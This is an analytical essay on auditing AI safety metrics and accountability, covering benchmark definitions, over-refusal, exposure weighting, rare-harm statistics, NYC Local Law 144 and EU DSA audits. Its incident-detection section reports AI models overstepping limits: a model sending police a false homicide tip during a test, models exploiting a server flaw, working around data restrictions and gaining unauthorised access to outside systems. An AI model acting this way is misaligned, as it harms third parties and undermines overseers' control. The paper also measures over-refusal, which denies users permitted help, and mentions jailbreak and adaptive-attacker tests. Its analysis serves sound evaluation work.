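*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and records how they define their metrics. Several familiar metric names refer to different measurements in different benchmarks. A high refusal rate is good on SafetyPrompts, which counts refusals of harmful requests, but a high over-refusal rate is bad on OR-Bench, which counts refusals of harmless ones. T3 rewards a model for declining to answer when it can't be certain. A "safety score" can mean that a model never leaked forbidden information, or it can be a weighted average of ratings for medical advice.

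Definitions of attack success rate vary just as much. Some benchmarks in the catalogue count every successful attempt, while others count each strategy only once or grade the severity of the result. Suppose testers try ten tricks on each of ten harmful requests, and only one trick works, but it works on all ten requests. The attack success rate is 10% if the testers count attempts, but 100% if they count requests that at least one trick got the model to answer.

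The number of attempts also affects whether a model passes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the model in which a simulated attacker adapts to its replies over several messages. The model passes only if it resists every attack. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would fail 1% of the time against one attack and about 63% of the time against a hundred.

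Solanke gives examples of such collisions but does not count how many of the 195 benchmarks have them. A single collision is enough to make an auditor's comparison unreliable, so the trace table should specify which requests the metric covers, who or what judges the replies, what counts as a failure and how the results are combined.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests, so an auditor also needs to measure how often the model refuses harmless ones. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use. For example, a chatbot might receive a million messages, including 1,000 harmful requests. A stricter filter that cuts unsafe answers from 2% to 1% of the harmful requests would prevent ten unsafe answers. If it also raises refusals of harmless messages from 0.1% to 0.5%, about 4,000 more harmless messages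 would go unanswered.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond Simulations* of what happens without this second indicator. Most of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. They tested Ash and several general-purpose models on 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. They put each question to each model 100 times, and a language model judged whether the reply answered it directly.

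| Risk, according to clinicians | Questions | Direct answers, GPT-5 | Direct answers, Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 5 | 89% | 27% |
| Medium | 10 | 62% | 18% |
| High | 5 | 34% | 0% |
| Very high | 6 | 0% | 0.2% |
| All questions | 30 | 54% | 11% |

The abstract presents 54% and 11% as the upper ends of ranges for "enabling or harmful content". But just over half of GPT-5's direct answers were to very-low-risk questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, or low-risk ones, such as how to help a friend who may be suicidal. On the most dangerous questions, where a direct answer is clearly wrong, the two models did equally well. Stamatis and colleagues also say Ash adjusted its directness to risk more appropriately, but GPT-5's rate of direct answers fell steadily as risk rose, while Ash directly answered the safest questions less often than the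 medium-risk ones.

Ash looks better on the high-risk questions, and an indirect reply may still be kind and useful. The average over all 30 questions can't show this because it counts helpful and lethal answers the same way.

One remedy is to report two numbers. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 gives both the model's refusal rate on harmless requests about suicide and self-harm (0.15%) and its rate of harmless replies to risky ones (98.8%). Another is to use a joint metric. Solanke describes the NESSiE benchmark, which pairs a case where the model must withhold information with one where it must provide it, and counts a success only if the model gets both right, so a model that always refuses scores zero. The joint rate can be lower than either separate rate, since a model that is right on 90 of 100 cases of each kind may get both cases right in as few as 80 pairs.

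### What safety benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to see how well they measure risk. They searched conference papers and preprints by keyword, then read the abstracts to confirm that each paper introduced a safety benchmark. After 160 benchmarks, they found no new patterns in further batches of 10 to 15, but they continued to 210 to make sure. Two researchers first coded ten benchmarks independently and compared their answers. The team then revised the coding rules and divided up the work, and a second person checked each entry.

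| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers known risks with predefined tests | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail results | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single messages, without a conversation | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

A "known risk" here is one that researchers have documented and can test with fixed material, such as a list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 benchmarks look for new forms of a risk that researchers anticipate, for instance by using a program to generate new jailbreaks. Five cover problems that are familiar from other research but often overlooked in safety tests, such as a model's loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data. Only two look for unforeseen behaviour.

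Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. The person checking an entry could see the original answer, which tends to produce more agreement than independent coding. The team also stopped when patterns repeated instead of drawing a random sample. But the main findings are so lopsided that modest coding errors would not change them.

A fixed test of a known risk is the right tool for checking whether an update has brought back an old fault, and a pass/fail result is enough if every failure is about equally serious. The figures therefore don't mean that 170 benchmarks are faulty. Problems arise when an auditor uses such a test to support a broad objective like "does not harm its users". Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks include an explicit statement of which risks they leave out.

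### Likelihood, severity and exposure

Safety engineers usually treat risk as a product:

risk = likelihood of a harmful event × severity of its consequences

A pass/fail benchmark measures neither factor. To estimate the likelihood, Yu and colleagues propose weighting its failure rate by prevalence, the share of real messages that fall into the category:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

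They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged ChatGPT conversations. Two rows of the table in their main text contain inconsistent figures. For violence and extremism, a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79% give an exposure of 0.15%, but the table lists 1.15%. For sexual content, 84.8% and 5.93% give 0.90%, but the table lists 0.12%.

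The paper's appendix shows that the prevalence figures are correct and that the refusal rates and results are swapped between the two rows. Swapping the prevalence figures instead would also produce both printed results. The corrected table below gives exposure as a number of messages.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused messages per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
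| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

An auditor who relied on the uncorrected table would work on violence first, although sexual content accounts for nearly ten times as much exposure. The general point still holds despite the error, because the refusal rates lie within 18 percentage points of each other while exposure varies by a factor of about 1,000.

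Weighting can also change which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues write that weighting preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a category but not for a total across categories. In their appendix, Claude 3 Opus refuses an average of 85% of requests across the four categories, and the small Llama 3 model refuses 83%. When the categories are weighted by prevalence, Opus does not refuse about 20,000 messages per million, compared with about 13,700 for Llama, because Opus refuses less of the sexual content that makes up most of the total.

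Exposure covers only the likelihood of harm, and risk also depends on severity. On these figures, self-harm would deserve priority over sexual content if the average self-harm failure did more than about 1,000 times as much damage. That is conceivable if a self-harm failure may contribute to a death and the sexual content failures are mostly explicit fiction for adults, but the auditor has to justify the number.

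The formula is also valid only if real messages in a category resemble the benchmark's prompts. But test writers choose prompts that a model should refuse, and many real messages are milder. The formula counts every reply that isn't a clear refusal as full exposure, including ambiguous replies, which AIR 2024 gives a middle score. For self-harm in particular, the share of unsafe replies would be a better starting point than one minus the refusal rate.

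Averages can hide severity as well. Yu and colleagues estimate what a medium-sized platform might owe each year for copyright violations by multiplying five factors:

0.6% (failures) × 1% (risky requests) × 0.2% (violations that reach court) × 3.65 million (requests) × $31,591 (damages) ≈ $14,000

They round this to $10,000 and stress that it is only illustrative. The damages figure is the midpoint of US court awards on a logarithmic scale, so it describes a typical award. But expected loss depends on the mean, which a few very large awards pull upwards. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the spread that Yu and colleagues report implies a mean about 13 times as high and a yearly loss of about $180,000. Harm to users may be similarly uneven, and if so, the severity of a typical failure is a poor guide to the total harm.

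### A test of teenagers' mental health conversations

Yu and colleagues also built their own benchmark about US teenagers who turn to chatbots for mental health support. It covers direct and indirect disclosures of distress, role-play and conversations of several messages. A language model graded the replies on five aspects of a scale for therapists' competence with young people, such as building trust and responding to what the patient says. To measure severity, the researchers adapted a tool for assessing children's needs and, with experts' help, converted its four levels to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

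They then estimated a monthly "burden" for each model:

burden = conversations × average of (severity × shortfall in competence)

The number of conversations is an estimate based on the number of teenagers who have used AI for mental health advice (5.4 million), an assumed number of conversations per month, each chatbot's reach among teenagers, and survey data on how common each problem is. The paper reports these results for suicide attempts that led to injury.

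| Model | Platform share | Replies below "Good" | "Monthly interactions" | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 |

Yu and colleagues report that the burden of GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. The two models had the same share of replies below "Good", but ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many teenagers. The higher burden therefore doesn't show that GPT is far more dangerous for a suicidal teenager.

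The obvious correction is to divide each burden by the number of interactions, which gives 0.34 for GPT, 0.55 for Gemini and 0.52 for Claude, and moves GPT from worst to best. But these values are suspiciously high. If the column contains all conversations, as the paper's formula implies, the average reply falls short by a third to a half of the maximum, even after weighting for severity. That is hard to reconcile with roughly 90% of replies being "Good" or better.

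The column probably counts only conversations with a reply below "Good", which fits better with another of the paper's results. In that result, 4.2% of teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about self-injury, or about 100,000 a month, had inadequate replies, which implies 2.4 million such conversations a month. If 46,200 were the total for suicide attempts with injury, self-injury would come up about 50 times as often. If 46,200 is 12.5% of the total, the total is 370,000 and self-injury comes up about six times as often, which is more plausible.

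| Model | All conversations, if the column counts only poor replies | Burden per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 370,000 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 144,000 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18,400 | 0.065 |

This order of the three models is the reverse of their order by total burden. (The Gemini row also fits a platform share of 23%, not the printed 10%.) ChatGPT's total burden is 14 times Claude's because it has about 20 times as many of these conversations, each with about two-thirds of the burden. If all of ChatGPT's teenage users in this situation moved to Claude, the estimated burden of their conversations would rise from 15,900 to about 24,000.

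The total burden is still the right figure for some decisions. A public health agency with one team of clinicians to advise developers should probably send that team to OpenAI, since a 10% improvement in GPT would remove more burden than making Claude perfect. A school choosing a chatbot, however, needs the burden per conversation, because how many people use a chatbot elsewhere doesn't affect how it responds to the school's pupils.

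Even the burden per conversation doesn't establish that GPT is safer than Claude. The grading model agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 replies, and with so few replies the true agreement could be from about 59% to 88%. The estimate also uses the share of teenagers who have a problem in place of the share of conversations about it. These shares may differ, because a teenager in crisis may talk to a chatbot about it every night or never mention it. Anthropic also restricts claude.ai to adults, so the teenagers who use it may be an unusual group. Yu and colleagues say that the burden does not estimate the probability of harm or the number of people harmed.

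### Tests of longer conversations

The benchmark tests conversations of several messages because a request can look innocent out of context. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 gives results for single messages and longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also reports results for the model on its own, as other companies receive it through the API, and on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt.

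| Result for Claude Sonnet 5 | Model alone | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single risky messages | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Refusals of single harmless messages | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| Appropriate handling of longer conversations | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |

The first two rows alone would misleadingly suggest that the problem is almost solved. "Appropriate" is a stricter standard than "harmless", so the drop to 63% does not mean that 37% of conversations did harm. But the card also describes a serious weakness. When a user mentioned a distressing event, such as losing a job, and later asked for information that could relate to a suicide method, the model usually recognised the risk but did not always act on it. It gave such information more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

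For the teenage chatbot, the difference between the columns matters most. A small firm that uses the model through the API gets the version that scored 63%, and it can't quote the 90% unless it adds comparable instructions and tests the result. The longer test also has a fairly small sample. If ±10 is a 95% range, the sample is about 90 conversations, which is why Anthropic could not call the fall from Sonnet 4.6's 74% statistically significant.

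Results for single messages and longer conversations can also change independently. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that these models gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but performed about the same as Claude Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message typically reveals the user's intent. It also includes separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for minors switched on, so they provide little evidence of how Astra responds to a teenager using an adult's account.

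OpenAI warns that error rates on many of its tests do not represent ordinary use, because it built those tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests also favour new models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although they are equally safe.

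Readers can check for such an effect in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compares two versions of GPT-5 both on hard tests and in real traffic.

| Topic | Fall in undesired replies, hard test | Estimated fall, real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 80% |
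| Suicide and self-harm | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% |

The hard tests exaggerated the improvement for two of the three topics, though not for suicide and self-harm. The real improvement seems to have been large for all three.

Relative figures leave out the starting rate. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), an update improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. The rate could have risen from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. An auditor should ask for the absolute rates and the number of conversations used to calculate them.

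### Harms too rare for a test to find

If a chatbot fails none of 1,000 tests, its true failure rate may still be too high. Suppose the rate is p and the tests are independent. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^1000, which is above 5% as long as p is below about 0.3%. At 95% confidence, then, the auditor can only say that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%, or some 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit for n clean tests is about 3/n. (It is a one-sided limit. The two-sided range that applies to the teenage chatbot's other thresholds would extend to 0.37%.)

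An auditor would need about 300,000 clean tests to show in this way that a failure occurs in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. Concentrating on dangerous situations is more efficient. If one conversation in 2,000 involves suicidal intent, there are 500 such conversations in a million. After 1,000 clean tests of such conversations, the limit of 0.3% applies to those 500, which leaves at most about 1.5 failures per million conversations from this cause. The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how often suicidal intent occurs and on test conversations that resemble real ones.

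The tests must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same prompt are not. Stamatis and colleagues collected 600 replies from GPT-5.1 to the six most dangerous questions. The model failed by answering directly 82 times, and 81 of those failures were on the same question. If the researchers had left that question out, they would have seen one failure in 500 replies. The effective sample size for estimating how the model handles new questions is therefore closer to six than to 600.

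Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry more than its expected load. They leave the size of the margin to experts and to each field's tolerance for risk, so an auditor who adds a margin should record who chose its size and why.

### Indicators from real use

Data from real conversations can supply the exposure figures that benchmarks lack. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress.

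| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Gizmodo converted OpenAI's figures for suicide into about 1.2 million people and nine million messages a week. Dividing one by the other would be a mistake, because OpenAI defined them differently. The share of users is based on explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

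These figures measure how often ChatGPT faces a dangerous situation, not how often it responds badly. OpenAI gives only relative reductions for bad responses in real traffic. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% of replies or from 1% to 0.35%. With nine million messages a week, the remaining bad replies would number 315,000 in the first case and 31,500 in the second.

Finding the relevant messages is also difficult. A random sample of 10,000 would include only about five with signs of suicidal thoughts, so a company needs a program to search for them. Suppose the program finds 90% of such messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 of the 500 relevant ones and wrongly flag about 1,000, so its precision would be only 31%. A company that reported the number of flags as the number of relevant messages would overstate the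 problem almost threefold. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between missing relevant messages and wrongly flagging others, and expects its estimates to change as its methods improve. Human judgement is uncertain too, as the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

Stamatis and colleagues looked for failures in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, all from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-injury risk. Ash's safety filter had already caught 456 of these and displayed crisis resources. Psychologists read the other 344 or so and found real risk in 80. In 77 of the 80, Ash itself had offered crisis resources in the conversation. The remaining three concerned self-injury, not suicide.

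The same three failures are 0.015% of all conversations, 0.38% of the flagged ones, and 3.75% of the risky conversations that the filter missed. The first rate is low mostly because the subject rarely comes up. The last is the most useful for judging how well Ash performs when its filter fails, but it is based on only 80 cases. The finding of no missed suicide risk is also uncertain, because at most 536 of the conversations had confirmed or probable risk of either kind. By the rule of three, a failure rate of 0.6% or more for suicide remains possible.

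The audit defines failure narrowly, counting a conversation as a failure only if the user did not receive crisis resources. A reply that gave a hotline number followed by a cruel remark would pass. But in one of the three failures, the user afterwards thanked Ash and reported that the urge to self-harm had gone.

Stamatis and colleagues call their result a lower bound because nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the language model had not flagged. They also made the search less sensitive halfway through. In the first 10,000 conversations, a flag in one of the model's four readings was enough to trigger human review, and the psychologists found three failures. In the second 10,000, review required three flags, and the psychologists found no failures.

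An auditor can put an upper limit on the number of failures such a search missed by having people read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If they read 1,000 of the 19,200 and found no failures, the true rate among the unflagged conversations could still be 0.3%, or about 58 conversations. That is far more than the three the researchers found. People would have to read most of the 19,200 to bring the limit down to three.

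## Choosing indicators of accountability

Accountability means that one party must answer to another for what a system does, supports its answers with evidence, and faces consequences if they are unsatisfactory. Slingshot AI could look for failures in 20,000 conversations because it had stored them and chose to search them, but a chatbot's replies don't show whether its developer stores or searches conversations. Two companies could run the same model with the same filters and produce identical replies, but if only one keeps records, investigates complaints and can be fined by a regulator, only that company is accountable.

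An auditor therefore has to measure how the organisation behaves, after establishing who answers to whom and what happens if the answer is poor.

### Four indicators and their cheap substitutes

Four indicators follow from this definition. Each has a substitute that costs less to collect but mostly measures paperwork.

| Indicator | Cheap substitute | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that an outsider can reconstruct from records | Share of systems with a logging policy or a completed form | Pick past decisions at random and have someone who was not involved explain them from the records |
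| Time from an incident to its detection and report | Time from detection to report | Stage test incidents and time the response |
| Share of complaints answered and of wrong decisions corrected | Share of complaints closed, or a low number of complaints | File test complaints and re-examine rejected ones |
| Share of audit findings fixed by a deadline | Share of recommendations accepted | Repeat the test that produced the finding |

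To explain why a hiring tool rejected someone, an outsider needs the version of the tool, the CV it processed, the score, the cut-off and the name of whoever acted on the result. Suppose an employer has a logging policy for all its tools. It scores 100% on a substitute indicator, the share of tools covered by such a policy. The auditor then draws 60 past rejections at random, and an outsider can explain 42 of them. The share of rejections an outsider can explain is therefore 70%, with a 95% confidence range from about 57% to 80%.

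The number of decisions corrected after complaints means little without an estimate of how many of the contested decisions were wrong. A benefits agency might answer all of 1,000 appeals and correct 50 decisions. If an independent reviewer re-examines 100 of the 950 rejected appeals and finds that ten were justified, then about 95 of the 950 were probably justified. The agency would have answered every appeal but corrected only about a third of the wrong decisions that people appealed against.

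Two examples from outside AI show why accepting a recommendation differs from carrying it out. The New York City Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, issued 134 recommendations in the 2024 fiscal year, and the agencies agreed to implement 74% of them in full. That percentage doesn't measure how many they carried out. In a follow-up audit of the city's Equal Employment Practices Commission, the Comptroller found that the commission had implemented all three earlier recommendations, although it had disagreed with two and had not responded to the third, so its completion rate was 100% despite an acceptance rate of zero. An agency could also accept every recommendation without implementing any.

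### How long an incident goes unnoticed

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages as part of an automated test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

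The delay between submission and notification was 81 days. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the incident more than two months after the submission. If so, at least 62 days passed before anyone at the company noticed, and at most 19 between discovery and notification. A company that measured the delay from detection could therefore report it as under three weeks. The police counted both periods and called the delay unacceptable.

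Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, such as models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and working around restrictions on paid data. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the false tip, but it was partly due to luck. If the website had not marked the tip as spam, a detective could have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

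Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January, and Anthropic noticed the gap only in August, while gathering material for the independent evaluator METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

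Average detection times leave out incidents that nobody has found. Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year, misses four and finds the other six after two days each, for an average of two days. If better monitoring then uncovers one of the four after 200 days, the average rises to about 30 days, even though the company now knows about more of its incidents. A fairer indicator is the share of incidents that staff detect within a fixed period. Since nobody knows the true number of incidents, the auditor can stage some. For the chatbot for teenagers, an auditor could arrange 50 conversations in which the product appears to encourage self-harm, without telling the monitoring team, and count how many the team finds within a week.

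Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Staging incidents would be one way to confirm this.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 made New York City the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. The city enacted the law in December 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, through its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public and candidates have received notice.

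An independent auditor must report the ratio of each group's selection rate to that of the group with the highest rate, with groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the law is meant to let job seekers make informed choices and to give employers and vendors a reason to adopt fairer tools. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

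The employer decides whether the law applies. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Two employers can use the same product and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. The duties fall on employers, not on the vendors, who usually hold the training data and the model.

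For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
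| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but an employer without a published audit may have had any of seven explanations:

- It did not use such a tool.
- It had not heard of the law.
- It had decided that its tool was not covered.
- It was still looking for an auditor.
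- It had an audit but had decided not to publish it.
- It sent notices to candidates by email or post.
- It had published the documents where the students could not find them.

Some of these missing documents reflect violations and others do not, but an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Eighteen audits would mean a compliance rate of 45% if 40 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 6% if 300 did. The employers' replies did not resolve this uncertainty, since 23 of the 26 that responded said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

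### Why the published audits look favourable

In the audits that the Cornell team collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Employers choose whether to publish their audits, so this does not show that discriminatory tools are rare. An employer with a poor result has a reason to keep it private, since publishing it could give evidence to a federal agency or a private litigant. The resulting costs may be much higher than the city's fines. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

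Selective publication can make tools look much better than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 employers each use one covered tool and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish 30% of the favourable audits and 2% of the unfavourable ones, the public sees 30 favourable audits and two unfavourable ones. About 94% of the published audits are then favourable, although only half of all the audits are.

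Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier nine ratios in 386, because it counts audits with any low ratio rather than the low ratios themselves. If one of an audit's 20 ratios is low, only 5% of its ratios are low, but the whole audit counts towards the 53%. The later collection was also larger.

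In 83% of these audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, a gap that would matter more than the choice of count. Suppose 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group are selected, and the highest group's rate is 50%, so the published ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown background all belonged to the first group, its selection rate could be from 45/150 to 95/150, depending on how many of them were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.6 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

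Some audits contained no evidence about real applicants. The rules allow invented test data if an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used invented data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the tool's scores with a random-number function. An inspector who only checked whether a report existed would have counted that employer as compliant. Audits were also not always repeated, as the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

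### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the audit in detail. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits under the law and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

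The state auditors interviewed officials, read DCWP's policies and complaint records, and placed test calls to 311, the city's public helpline. Most of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The auditors also re-examined 32 companies DCWP had already reviewed. They identified 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting, while DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective".

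These 17 are potential violations, and nobody has established how many were real. The comparison also could not reveal the most basic violation, using a covered tool without publishing an audit, because all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it relies mainly on complaints for such evidence and receives very few. The test calls offer one explanation for the low number. Another is that applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. In these conditions, a low number of complaints is almost no evidence of how employers behave.

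DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, or 77%. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and technical help with reviewing audits. Citing limited resources, it declined to research why complaints are so rare, to look for violations beyond complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. The acceptance rate counts every recommendation equally, but the ones DCWP resisted would have done the most to reveal employers that publish nothing.

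### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, goes further than Local Law 144. The largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Any opinion that is not fully positive is supposed to come with recommendations.

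Many obligations use vague words such as "timely", so the audit opinion depends on who defines them. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), Holznagel read most of the first reports, which 19 providers published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, generally copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook's own definition where one existed. For decisions on users' complaints, Facebook had defined "timely" as within 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no instance in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

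The definition of a timely decision can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose a platform decides 96% of complaints within 72 hours but only 40% within 24. It passes a 95% threshold under its own 72-hour definition but falls far short under a 24-hour one, even though users' experience is the same. As with any objective, the auditor should record who set the definition and report the result under at least one alternative.

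Auditors disagree with Holznagel about whether they may go beyond a platform's own benchmarks. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the EU's detailed audit rules base the criteria on the platform's internal benchmarks, and the final text dropped any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own. Deloitte, which audits LinkedIn, notes that an auditor can still comment on a benchmark in a "positive with comments" opinion. Holznagel reads the same rules more narrowly, arguing that auditors may adopt a platform's metrics but not its interpretation of the law, because the DSA requires them to assess compliance with the DSA itself. His reading fits the purpose of an independent audit better, but even on Deloitte's reading, an auditor who considers 72 hours too slow can say so in the report.

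An opinion with comments can also mean that the auditor had nothing to test. X's *2025 BDO Audit Implementation Report* (2025) includes one on the duty to engage in good faith with bodies that settle disputes out of court. BDO, the auditor, acknowledged that X had a process for this, but no case had arisen during the audit period, and BDO made no recommendation. A reader who sees only the label can't tell this from a criticism of X's benchmark, so an auditor who summarises such opinions should say whether the company complied in practice or only has a procedure that nobody has used.

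Totals can mislead as well. KPMG (2026), whose firm audits TikTok, compared the first two years.

| Opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Yet Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 19 platforms received negative opinions in the second year, while only Stripchat received a fully positive one and Snapchat a positive one with comments. KPMG's percentages are apparently shares of obligations, whereas Compact's figures are numbers of platforms. If a platform has 50 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, it has a 95% chance of receiving at least one.

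KPMG's figures add up to 100% in both years, so they seem to exclude obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. There were many of these in the first round. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok, because the European Commission was investigating the platforms. Holznagel sees no legal basis for these omissions and points out that an audit matters most for these obligations. FTI Consulting, which audited X, did assess obligations under investigation and documented shortcomings. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then replaced FTI with BDO. A rise in positive opinions may therefore reflect better conduct, easier benchmarks or a different auditor.

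The tests often provided little evidence. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. One success shows that the function exists but not how often it works. FTI, by contrast, applied readability tests to X's terms of service, so its criterion did not come from X.

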